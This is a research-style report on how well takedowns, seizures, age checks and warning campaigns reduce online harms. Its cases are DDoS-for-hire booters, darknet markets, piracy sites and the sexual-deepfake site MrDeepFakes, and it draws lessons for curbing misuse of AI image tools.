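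1. They took weekly searches for Pornhub in Louisiana and in the other states and Washington, D.C., which serve as "donors" to the mix.
2. They gave each donor a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the mix followed Louisiana as closely as possible over the 52 weeks before the law. In essence, a computer searches for the weights that make the sum of the squared weekly gaps smallest. The best mix was about 31 percent Alabama, 16 percent Oklahoma, 15 percent Maryland, 15 percent Illinois and 13 percent Delaware, with small amounts of five other states.
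3. They kept those weights fixed and followed the mix after the law began. The gap between Louisiana and the mix is the estimated effect. Searches for Pornhub were about 35 points lower in Louisiana on Google's 100-point scale, and searches for XVideos were about 24 points higher.
4. They ran placebo tests. In such a test, the researcher pretends that a donor had passed the law on the same date, builds a synthetic version of that donor, and measures its gap. Repeating this for every donor shows how large a gap can appear where no law existed.

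If there were no real effect, Louisiana's gap would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 percent, of being the largest of the 51. Louisiana ranked first or second for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs, but not for the general term "porn". The VPN result is still weak, because the rise faded quickly and a different significance test gave a p-value of 0.58, which is no evidence of an effect. Louisiana is also one of the few states where Pornhub stayed open behind an age check, so fewer people there needed a VPN.

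A close match before the law offers some reassurance, but it can result from over-fitting, in which the weights reproduce random ups and downs that won't recur. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) discusses this danger. One way to check for it is to choose the weights using only the first nine months of the pre-law data and see whether the mix predicts the next three.

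Lang and colleagues used a generalised version of the method that allows for different starting dates, so that they could cover all the states together. They calculated 800 estimates for each search term, varying choices such as the period and the statistical model. The sign was as expected in 98 percent of the Pornhub estimates and 81 percent of the VPN estimates. All the exceptions came from versions that dated the policy from the law's passage instead of the day it took effect.

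The donors must also be unaffected by the policy, as the Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* explains, which is hard to guarantee online. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check services on more than 500 websites in New York, which had no age-check law. Other states' laws covered most of those sites. If the checks reduce viewing in New York, using it as a donor makes the laws look less effective than they were. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *Be alert to unexpected benefits*, warns that this kind of diffusion can lead an evaluator to abandon a measure that works.

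A worldwide ban by an app store is harder still to evaluate, because no country is unaffected. The evaluator could use other categories of app as donors, but not categories that users of the banned apps might switch to. In a study of nudify apps, photo-editing apps would be a bad choice for that reason. Weather apps would be safe but might have nothing in common with nudify apps.

### Common errors

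When researchers don't measure every place that activity could move to, a control usually looks more effective than it was. Ratcliffe and Breen point out that street crimes displaced beyond a narrow destination zone can land in the comparison area, which exaggerates the improvement in the treated area. If the zone is too large, a modest rise is hard to detect among all the other crimes there. Brown and colleagues covered a wide range of sites, but Comscore's category of adult sites leaves out Reddit and OnlyFans. They checked three social platforms separately and found possible increases on TikTok and Reddit, but these were too small to account for even half of the lost viewing. The Phoenix Center (2025) tracked searches for "free porn" to catch substitutes whose names it didn't know. None of these methods would detect an image model running on someone's own computer, because it needs no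 website. Research on deepfake forums and estimates of smuggled chips have similar gaps.

People may also act before a control begins. A user who hears that a hosted model will soon refuse to make nude pictures can download an open-weight model, and an operator can arrange a new host. The last weeks before the control are then a poor baseline. In the states that Brown and colleagues studied, time on Pornhub was about 0.05 minutes a week higher in the last month before the block than in the three months before that, relative to other states. The difference is statistically significant and might reflect a last rush, but it is much smaller than the later fall of 0.76 minutes. The starting date can also be unclear. The Texas law took effect in September 2023, but Pornhub fought it in court and blocked Texans only in March 2024. An evaluator who used the September date would have counted six months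 of normal access as a failure of the block.

With AI, the hardest error to avoid may be confusing displacement with growth. Suppose misuse of a restricted tool falls from 1,000 cases to 600 while misuse of another tool rises from 500 to 900. If misuse of comparable tools elsewhere doubled over the same period, the second tool would have reached 1,000 cases anyway, and the quotient is slightly positive, at 0.07. Growth can also hide a policy's success. Reports involving generative AI rose about fourteenfold in a year at the main US child-exploitation hotline. At that rate, a policy that prevented half of the cases would still leave about seven times as many as the year before. A control series helps only if it grows at the rate that the restricted tool would have without the restrictions, and hosted and open-weight models don't necessarily improve or spread at the same speed.

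A policy can also change how much misuse comes to light. In Camden, recorded drug crime in the treated area rose by 81 percent during the patrols, then fell to 67 percent below its pre-patrol level in the seven weeks after they ended. Ratcliffe and Breen had expected a rise during the patrols, since police mostly record drug crime when they find it themselves, and more officers find more of it. Similarly, a takedown law gives victims a reason to report pictures they would previously have kept quiet about, so reports may go up while the number of pictures goes down. Surveys of victims avoid this problem, but they need large samples because most people aren't victims in any given year.

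Finally, counts of posts and visits can miss differences in harm. Suppose a ban prevents 400 fakes of film stars on a public website, and 100 fakes of schoolgirls appear in group chats instead. The quotient is −0.25, as in the first example. But if each fake of a schoolgirl does five times as much harm as one of a film star, total harm rises by a quarter of the amount the ban prevented. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) explains how to weight crimes by harm. The researcher has to estimate the change separately for each type of crime, then weight the estimates and add them up. Putting weighted totals straight into the formula would give the wrong margin of error, because ten crimes with a weight of 10 and 25 crimes with a weight of 4 represent the same harm but not the same uncertainty. The weights are a value judgement, and evaluators should choose them before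 they see the results.

### What to collect before a control begins

Most of these problems are difficult to repair afterwards. An evaluator should therefore start collecting data before the control begins, and if possible before anyone announces it:

- Weekly counts of misuse in the controlled channel for at least a year, along with the dates of the announcement, the legal deadline and the first real enforcement. Lang and colleagues needed 52 weeks to build Louisiana's synthetic control.
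- An estimate of coverage. For fake nudes, this could come from asking a sample of victims, schools and police forces which tool the offender had used, including cases that involved no app or website.
- A written list of likely destinations, with counts for each. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends choosing destinations for which there is a specific reason to expect movement, even if they are far away, and keeping them separate from the control group.
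- Records that follow the same people or devices from one service to another, with their consent and without relying on internet addresses for their location. Totals for each website can't show whether a newcomer at one site is a former customer of another.
- A control group that has already passed a test. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004), in *Closing Off Opportunities for Crime*, studied lockable gates across the alleys behind houses in Liverpool. They first checked that burglary in those blocks had followed the same trend as in the wider police area for two years. The gates also went up at different times in different places, and a platform could introduce a filter in the same way, country by country.
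- A survey of how many people have been victims, and how many of them told anyone. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield cite a British survey in which up to 75 percent of crime never reached the police.
- For a sample of cases, the victim's age, how many people saw the picture, how long it stayed up, and whether the offender knew her.

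## What happened when illegal online services were closed?

Researchers can count denial-of-service attacks without knowing which website sold them, so it is less of a problem if they don't know where customers go after a site closes. Such an attack floods a computer or network with traffic until it stops working. The websites that sell them, known as booters, charge as little as a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Some customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Police believe that most customers are minors.

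*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied what was then the largest crackdown on booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On 5 May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December and come back.

The researchers had helped the police prepare, which gave them unusually good data. They hosted the warning page that people saw when they tried to visit a seized site, and it logged 2.7 million visits in under eight months. They used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, for the sites' earlier traffic and for traffic to their replacements. They counted attacks in four ways. Two counts came from networks of honeypots, decoy servers that record attackers' attempts to use them. A third came from alerts collected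 by Netscout, a network security company, and the fourth from the running totals that booters display to impress customers. The team also read forum posts and messages in the booters' Telegram channels.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and most used a name very similar to the old one. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically within two days. The typical time between registering a new domain and having a working site also fell, from eight hours after the first wave to two hours after the second.

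Most customers did not follow the services to their new domains. The seized domains had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks after the first wave of seizures their replacements were getting about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss of traffic at 80 to 90 percent, although the rounded visit counts imply about 75 to 80 percent.

Attacks fell by much less. Vu and colleagues report that they fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave, for at most about six weeks, and did not fall significantly after the second. They also fitted a statistical model to each count to allow for trends and seasons. The table converts their results into percentages and adds the model's estimate for the previous Christmas, when there were no mass seizures.

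| Source of the count | After the December 2022 seizures | Around Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First honeypot network | 39% fall | 37% fall |
| Second honeypot network | 43% fall | No significant change |
| Netscout alerts, for the type of attack booters usually sell | 16% fall | 18% fall |
| Booters' own totals | 13% fall | No significant change |

In two of the four counts, attacks fell about as much at a Christmas without seizures as at the one with them. The data cover only two Christmases, so no model could reliably separate the effect of the seizures from that of Christmas. Vu and colleagues think the seizures did contribute, because 2022 was the only year in which all four counts fell significantly. But they treat their estimate as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

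### Why attacks recovered without the visitors

Part of the explanation is that the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. They didn't grow unusually fast afterwards. The recovery came mainly from small new services, none of which captured much of the market.

Visits are also a poor measure of attacks, because some customers order far more than others. Months after the first wave, one customer's software was still sending orders to a booter that no longer existed, largely causing a surge of about 500 orders a day. Vu and colleagues suspect that this customer was reselling attacks. For example, a booter might have 90 customers who each order one attack a week and ten who each order 20. If the 90 give up when the site closes and the ten find its new address, the booter loses 90 percent of its customers but only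 31 percent of its attacks. Five new heavy customers, anywhere in the market, would more than replace the lost attacks.

A booter's website is also only the place where it sells attacks. Many of those attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines that belong to other people, and those machines stay online when the police seize a domain. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers to examine an earlier operation, in which the FBI seized 15 domains in December 2018. Requests to the machines that attackers exploit fell by 60 percent or more for two common methods, but there was no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. One of the seized booters was operating from a spare domain within three days, and its customers' old passwords still worked.

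In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) estimated that the same operation reduced attacks by about 32 percent for at least ten weeks. They think Kopp and colleagues found less of an effect because four months of data was too little to account for seasonal changes. The two teams also measured attacks at different points. Collier and colleagues relied mainly on honeypots, which record the requests that attackers send, and Kopp and colleagues agree that those requests fell. The same difference may explain why, in the later study by Vu and colleagues, honeypots showed falls of about 40 percent while Netscout's alerts, which come from networks carrying the attack traffic, showed a fall of only 16 percent. The honeypot figures may therefore overstate how much the attacks reaching victims fell.

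### How much of the market closes at once

The 2018 operation seized far fewer domains than the one in 2022, but its effect seems to have lasted longer, probably because it removed two of the three largest booters, whereas the two largest survived in 2022. After the 2018 operation, the market did not start growing again until March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The number of closures, which police forces tend to announce, is therefore a poor guide to an operation's effect.

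Collier and colleagues also studied the closure of a single large booter, Webstresser. Police seized it in April 2018 and arrested its alleged administrators. Attacks worldwide fell by 21 percent, but the drop began two weeks later and lasted only three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The longest worldwide effect they found came in October 2016, when Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The forum's owner had spoken by phone with an FBI agent beforehand. Attacks fell by 30 percent for 13 weeks, although the action closed no booters. Customers had used the section to find and compare booters, so closing it affected the whole market, much as a search engine can by removing a whole category of results. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before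 it closed too.

These durations are less certain than they look. Collier and colleagues first identified periods when attacks were well below the expected trend, then matched them to events in the news. Something other than the closures may have caused some of the drops, and the method would have missed a closure that had a small effect.

Research on film and television piracy supports the idea that closing many substitutes together works better than closing one. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users. After the first block, users of The Pirate Bay mostly went to other piracy sites or used VPNs, and their use of legal services hardly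 changed. After each of the larger blocks, former users of the blocked sites watched more on paid legal services.

If one piracy site closes, its users can move to another that is nearly as good. After 19 close, the remaining sites may be slower, less familiar or full of malware, and a legal subscription starts to look like less trouble. Most AI misuse has no lawful alternative of this kind. There is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate, for example, so a pupil who runs out of easy tools has to give up or try a harder one. The piracy results may therefore not predict how many would give up.

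The US law FOSTA-SESTA shows how jurisdiction limits this approach. Since April 2018 it has made websites liable for knowingly facilitating prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist, a site for classified adverts, closed its personals section shortly before the law took effect, and the US authorities seized Backpage, the dominant site for sex advertising, days before the president signed it. Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, found that advertising sites based abroad then grew. American law did not easily reach these sites. The law and the seizure came so close together that it is hard to tell which caused the move abroad.

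The British piracy blocks were applied by users' internet providers, so a site hosted abroad was as easy to block as one hosted in London. However, users could get around the blocks with a VPN, which would not have worked if the sites had been closed.

### How darknet markets regroup

Trade recovers fastest on darknet markets, hidden websites where people buy and sell illegal goods, mainly drugs. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examines 24 closures between 2011 and 2019 using Bitcoin's public record of payments. After a closure, total trade across these markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases.

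The estimate of how many people moved is based on "returning users", people active on a given day who had also been active in the previous week. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users on other markets was 85 percent of the number expected without the closure. This measure is a poor guide to occasional customers, and about 38 percent of all users in the data made only one transaction. The method also depends on grouping Bitcoin addresses that seem to belong to the same person, so someone who moved with a new wallet could be mistaken for someone who had quit.

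The customers who moved made larger trades, with a median of about $3,900, compared with about $390 for those who did not move. A closure therefore removes many customers but little of the trade. The booters that returned may also have lost mainly their smaller customers, but Vu and colleagues could not track individuals between booters closely enough to check.

Buyers and sellers also have to find each other again, and they do so with no obvious organiser. In the first week, an average of 66 percent of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. That market's share of all darknet trade roughly doubled, to 27 percent, within about six days. Buyers and sellers each prefer a market with many of the other, so the largest remaining market is the natural place to meet.

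A booter customer needs only one working service and gains little from the presence of other customers. Collier and colleagues found that small booters sometimes collapsed under the number of new customers who arrived after a closure. Nudify tools are more like booters, since their users don't need to meet a seller or read other buyers' reviews. Those users should therefore be less likely to gather in one place, though not necessarily less likely to find another tool.

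### Repeating the seizures

If one closure has an effect for a few weeks, repeated closures might extend it. The second wave of booter closures is the most direct test of this so far, and the result was disappointing. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave had already driven out the least committed operators, leaving the most determined and best prepared. They also think more waves might eventually wear down the rest.

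Police have continued to seize domains. In April 2026 the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* put the total at more than 100 in four years. It described the new action as building on the success of earlier cases, but gave no figures for the effect on attacks. Five months later the department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that advertised itself as the longest-running of its kind. The department had already seized another of the site's domains in 2022, Greig (2026) reported in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. Cybersecurity experts said the site had more than 550,000 users. Its operators had almost four years between the seizures to rebuild.

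Even a short effect can be useful if it comes at the right time. Police often seize booters just before Christmas, when children are at home playing games and attacks tend to rise. Six weeks with fewer attacks would cover the holidays. Takedowns are harder to time against misuse that isn't seasonal, such as making fake nudes, though the start of a school year may be an exception.

Repeated seizures also burden operators, as payment cut-offs do. After each seizure, booter operators had to buy domains, rebuild their sites, give customers extra days as compensation and announce the new address. An operator with a large income can keep doing this, but most booters earn very little. Vu and colleagues found operators selling their source code or looking for freelance programming work, and one wrote that his illegal income was "risky and unsustainable".

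### Warning the customers

Closing a service doesn't remove the demand for it, so police have also tried to dissuade customers directly. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

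Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where nobody saw the adverts. Both had been rising in 2017. During the campaign, the slope of the US trend line rose from 5.3 to 6.8, while the UK slope fell from 3.2 to almost exactly zero. UK attacks started rising again in August, a couple of months after the adverts stopped. Because UK attacks stopped growing during the campaign but did not fall, Collier and colleagues infer that it discouraged newcomers more than existing customers.

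That would be a far longer effect than any seizure achieved, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but later campaigns have not reproduced it. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries, using a difference-in-differences design with other European countries for comparison. Five showed no significant effect. In Portugal attacks fell by 36 percent, and during one of the Dutch campaigns they rose by 30 percent. (In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it thought the police had broken its advertising rules.)

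Moneva and Leukfeldt offer one explanation for the difference, which is that the NCA was also visiting suspected users at home during the British campaign. The visits may have worked on their own or in combination with the adverts. If so, the cheap adverts might achieve little without the expensive visits.

Their study can't rule out a useful effect, however. The five non-significant estimates are each very imprecise, and they range from a 27 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The researchers also had to count attacks by the victim's country, although the adverts reached people in the attacker's country. Records from one booter suggest that about 48 percent of its attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that is typical, an advert that stopped a fifth of Dutch customers would reduce attacks on the Netherlands by only about a tenth, which would be easy to miss in noisy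 data.

Police are now contacting customers on a much larger scale. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), an April operation involving police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people identified as users of DDoS-for-hire services and took down 53 domains. A personal letter is more like a home visit than an advert because it tells the recipient that the police know who he is.

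Warning people when they search could also work for nudify tools. A pupil who searches for one has usually not made a picture yet, and a warning might put him off. It can also discourage him from using any such tool, including those that no regulator has found. It would do less to stop someone fixated on a former partner, who probably already knows that his behaviour is wrong.

### Making customers distrust the market

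The NCA also set up fake booters before the December 2022 seizures. Everyone who registered saw a warning that attacks are illegal, and the police visited a few of them. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, explains that the broader purpose was to make customers wonder whether the next booter they tried belonged to the police.

The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they had about a third as many visits as all the seized and returning domains combined. Within about a week, hardly anyone was visiting them. Their effect on trust is harder to measure, because Vu and colleagues could not separate it from the effect of the seizures and arrests. On Hack Forums, they found some members warning others about the fake sites, and more talk of arrest than five years earlier.

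Darknet market closures suggest that distrust does not keep committed customers away for long. In half of the 24 closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied, the market's own administrators stole the users' money and disappeared. Customers then had good reason to distrust the next market, but most active customers joined it within days.

Police have also exploited users' tendency to move to other services. After the authorities closed AlphaBay, the largest darknet market, in July 2017, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly running. The police then closed Hansa. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) found that forum posts about a third market, Dream Market, peaked a week later, which suggests that users had moved again. According to research that Collier and colleagues cite, an earlier police action against darknet markets,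 Operation Onymous, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect on trade.

Booter customers are less committed and seem to take fewer precautions. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a publicly known VPN or other proxy. Many customers had believed that buying an attack was legal, or that nobody enforced the law. Vu and colleagues found that this belief had become much less common on Hack Forums by 2023, and the change has lasted longer than the six-week fall in attacks. A pupil who thinks of a fake nude as a joke may be making a similar mistake about the law, and once he learns what the law is, he is unlikely to forget it when another site opens.

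## Did closing the largest deepfake site reduce sexual deepfakes?

MrDeepFakes, for years the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, started because Reddit closed a forum called r/deepfakes in 2018. The site opened about a week later, and many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). It was a video library and a meeting place for people who made deepfakes. By November 2023 it had 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, and visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times, according to academic research quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). NPR also reported that about 95 percent of the targets were female celebrities.

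On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepFakes closed. According to a notice on its homepage, a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, the site had lost data, and it would not relaunch. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider to act.

This is close to the ideal result for a regulator. One supplier withdrew, and the site stayed closed, unlike about half of the booters that lost their domains in December 2022. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), the most detailed study of what happened next, concludes that the vote and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Its data show that deepfake posting didn't fall on the sites studied, but there is much weaker evidence that the closure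 caused the rise it found.

### Three other sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected posts from three sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They don't name two of the sites because publicity could send them more visitors.

- Website A is a large pornography forum. Its deepfake section allows only fakes of adults who are well known enough to meet the site's criteria.
- Website B is an image site where uploaders label their own posts. Its labels include "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
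- 4chan is an anonymous message board. On its "Adult Requests" board, people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts and classed 86 percent as requests for fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

For each of these sections, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections, such as those for amateur pictures or for material copied from OnlyFans. Using sections of the same site keeps a general rise in its popularity from being counted as an effect. The House vote and the closure came too close together for their effects to be separated, so the researchers treated them as one event, starting on 28 April.

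The table gives the average weekly difference between each section and its synthetic control after that date. A "new contributor" is someone who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Section | Weekly difference | Rank in placebo tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 111 more new contributors | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
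| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 11 more new contributors | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | 3,294 more posts | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Over the whole study, Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week, Website B's AI label about 900, and 4chan's board about 10,000. The increases therefore equal about half of normal activity in Website A's section, a ninth under Website B's label and a third on 4chan's board.

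The p-values come from placebo tests like the one for Louisiana's age-check law. Here the researchers ranked the sections by the ratio of the synthetic control's fitting error after 28 April to its error before. A high ratio means the section followed its control closely until the event and then departed from it. The p-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections in the test, so it cannot be lower than one divided by that number.

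Only ten 4chan boards were suitable for the test, so the p-value could not have been below 0.1, no matter how much requests had risen. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because its p-value reached that minimum, but it is not significant by the usual 5 percent standard.

Even so, five first places in seven tests are hard to attribute to luck, although posts and contributors on the same site are not independent measures because they tend to rise together. Something affected deepfake posting that did not affect other pornography, but the placebo tests can't identify what it was.

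### Was the rise displacement?

Website A was a likely destination for MrDeepFakes users, since both sites dealt mainly in fakes of celebrities. But its deepfake section began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed, and the gap was clear by mid-April.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the Act, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks from illegal content by 16 March. When they reran the analysis with 16 March as the starting date, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio used in the placebo tests rose from 79 to 635. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust, but it seems to be better evidence that the change came before the vote. The earlier date counts the early rise as part of the effect instead of as a poor fit before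 the event, so the fit looks much better.

The section had also been below its synthetic control in November and December 2024. A section that starts below its control and ends above it may have been growing faster all along, and the gap would then have kept widening without any vote or closure. 4chan's requests board was also below its control until mid-April.

Some people worried about an American law may have moved early to Website A, which ignores removal requests and appears to operate from Belize. In that case, the law would have caused the move rather than the closure, and posting on MrDeepFakes should have declined in March and April. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't have weekly figures for MrDeepFakes.

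Better AI tools could also explain much of the rise. If a new model made convincing fakes easier to produce that spring, deepfake posts would increase while posts of pictures copied from OnlyFans would not. An estimate using a synthetic control built from the OnlyFans section and others like it would then count all of the growth as an effect of the vote and the closure. A more informative comparison would be AI-made pornography of fictional characters, which benefits from the same tools but isn't covered by the Act. If it had grown just as fast, the closure would explain little of the rise in deepfakes.

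Website B is especially exposed to this problem. It introduced its "AI-generated" label only recently, so some of the increase may come from uploaders getting used to it. The label also covers anything made with AI, which presumably includes pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" labels are closer to what MrDeepFakes offered, and neither changed significantly. (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that uploaders may have started avoiding those two labels.)

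The timing on Website B only partly fits migration. New contributors increased right after the closure, but AI posts dipped slightly and did not rise sharply until mid-June, about six weeks later. By comparison, most customers of closed darknet markets had regrouped within days.

The 4chan result is complicated by an incident that took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, because the House voted three days after it came back. The period before the vote therefore ends with a collapse in activity, and the period after it begins with a recovery that lasted until about 19 May. The comparison boards went through the same outage, which helps, but users may have returned to some boards faster than to others.

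In the same weeks, in May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai removed models that reproduce real people. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, examined 282,154 comments posted on a different 4chan board between June and November of that year. Mentions of models and other tools for making fakes rose briefly in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. They have no data from before June, so this is only a suggestion. But someone who could no longer download a model of a particular woman might ask a stranger on 4chan to make the picture, and the data would not distinguish that person from a former MrDeepFakes user.

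The requests are in some ways less likely to have come from former MrDeepFakes users than from other people, because the site specialised in celebrities and most of the requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read were for fakes of people the poster knew.

The extra 3,294 posts a week on the "Adult Requests" board could mean many more fakes, or mainly more people asking for them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that users there do fulfil requests, but they counted every post, including replies and conversation. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image, or about 0.4 percent, received a response. Their software misses some responses, so the real share is probably higher, and practice on the "Adult Requests" board may be different.

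### How much did MrDeepFakes account for?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not estimate a net reduction or follow individual users from one site to another. But they quote lifetime totals for MrDeepFakes of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors, which allow a rough check.

MrDeepFakes averaged about 134 posts a week over seven years (48,734 in total), while Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepFakes was probably busier than its average towards the end, but to account for that increase it would have had to be more than five times as busy and lose every post to Website A. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks is about 2,550 people, which is also more than had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes. Some of them may be the same people returning after two months without posting, and some may be former viewers who began to post. A post on Website A may also be a single picture, which takes less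 work than a video. Still, most of the growth probably had another cause, as must have been true of the extra crime in Bogotá.

The data are therefore compatible with the closure having modestly reduced sexual deepfakes despite the rise, or having backfired. Suppose MrDeepFakes had been publishing 134 posts a week and half of them moved to Website A. The closure would have prevented 67 posts a week, and something else would have caused the other 670 posts a week of Website A's increase. The closure could also have backfired, for example if news of it introduced more people to deepfakes than the closure led to give them up.

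They also suggest that MrDeepFakes accounted for only a small share of new posts. It had 134 a week, less than a tenth of the combined total for itself and Website A. Even if all its contributors had stopped for good, the drop would have been hard to see among sites that were growing this quickly. MrDeepFakes was the largest known site devoted to deepfakes, but general pornography sites had bigger deepfake sections.

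MrDeepFakes may have had a much larger share of viewing than of posting. The earlier study of MrDeepFakes named the site partly because it was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, and the site's videos averaged about 35,000 views each. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those viewers found the same videos elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think the audience grew along with the number of posts, and that their counts therefore understate the total. They may be right, but posting and viewing can move in opposite directions. After the booter seizures of December 2022, visits fell far more than attacks did. An actress may be better off if a search for her name no longer brings up a MrDeepFakes video on the first page, even if strangers are posting more fakes of her in places that fewer people visit.

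### Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Act was mostly a warning during the months that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. The first of its two main parts makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or fake. For a fake of an adult, the person must be identifiable, the image must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must either intend harm or cause it. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that this part took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Because this part applies to publishing, a pupil who makes a fake of a classmate and shows it to nobody has not broken it. Supplying the tool does not by itself break it either.

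The second part applies to platforms and took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to request removal, and the 48-hour deadline also covers known identical copies of the image. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. The week before, its chairman had sent 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, a written reminder of the deadline. Later in May, the FTC warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

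A duty of this kind works unevenly across the three sites in the study. Website B already seems to respond to removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. Website A has no procedure for requests. 4chan publishes instructions for making a request, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could process one, and users may have saved the picture by then. The duty could therefore push posts from sites like Website B to sites like Website A, but a victim would still benefit if her pictures disappeared from the large platforms where her friends and colleagues might see them.

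Because sites like Website A ignore requests, the US authorities have begun to seize domains. They made the first seizure under the Act in June 2026, taking two domains from a site that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the Americans, who gave evidence to France, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reported that French investigators counted 14,000 people in the site's pictures and videos, and about 200,000 user accounts. A Paris court was due to try the alleged operator in July. The arrest distinguishes this operation from the closure of MrDeepFakes, and from seizures of booter domains whose owners remain free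 to register new ones.

Prosecutors have pursued individual publishers too. In May 2026 the FBI arrested two men who had allegedly posted thousands of fakes since the criminal ban took effect. Each faces up to two years in prison. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one of them posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, with millions of views. If the allegations are true, a few prolific posters may account for a large share of what people see, and arresting them could have a larger effect than their small number suggests.

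The first person convicted under the Act, an Ohio man, received a far longer sentence. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reported that a judge sent him to prison for 15 years in September 2026. Most people who post fakes are unlikely to receive a similar sentence, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His case is more useful as an example of a determined misuser. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty* reported that he was harassing former partners and had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone. A ban by any one of those providers would hardly have slowed him down.

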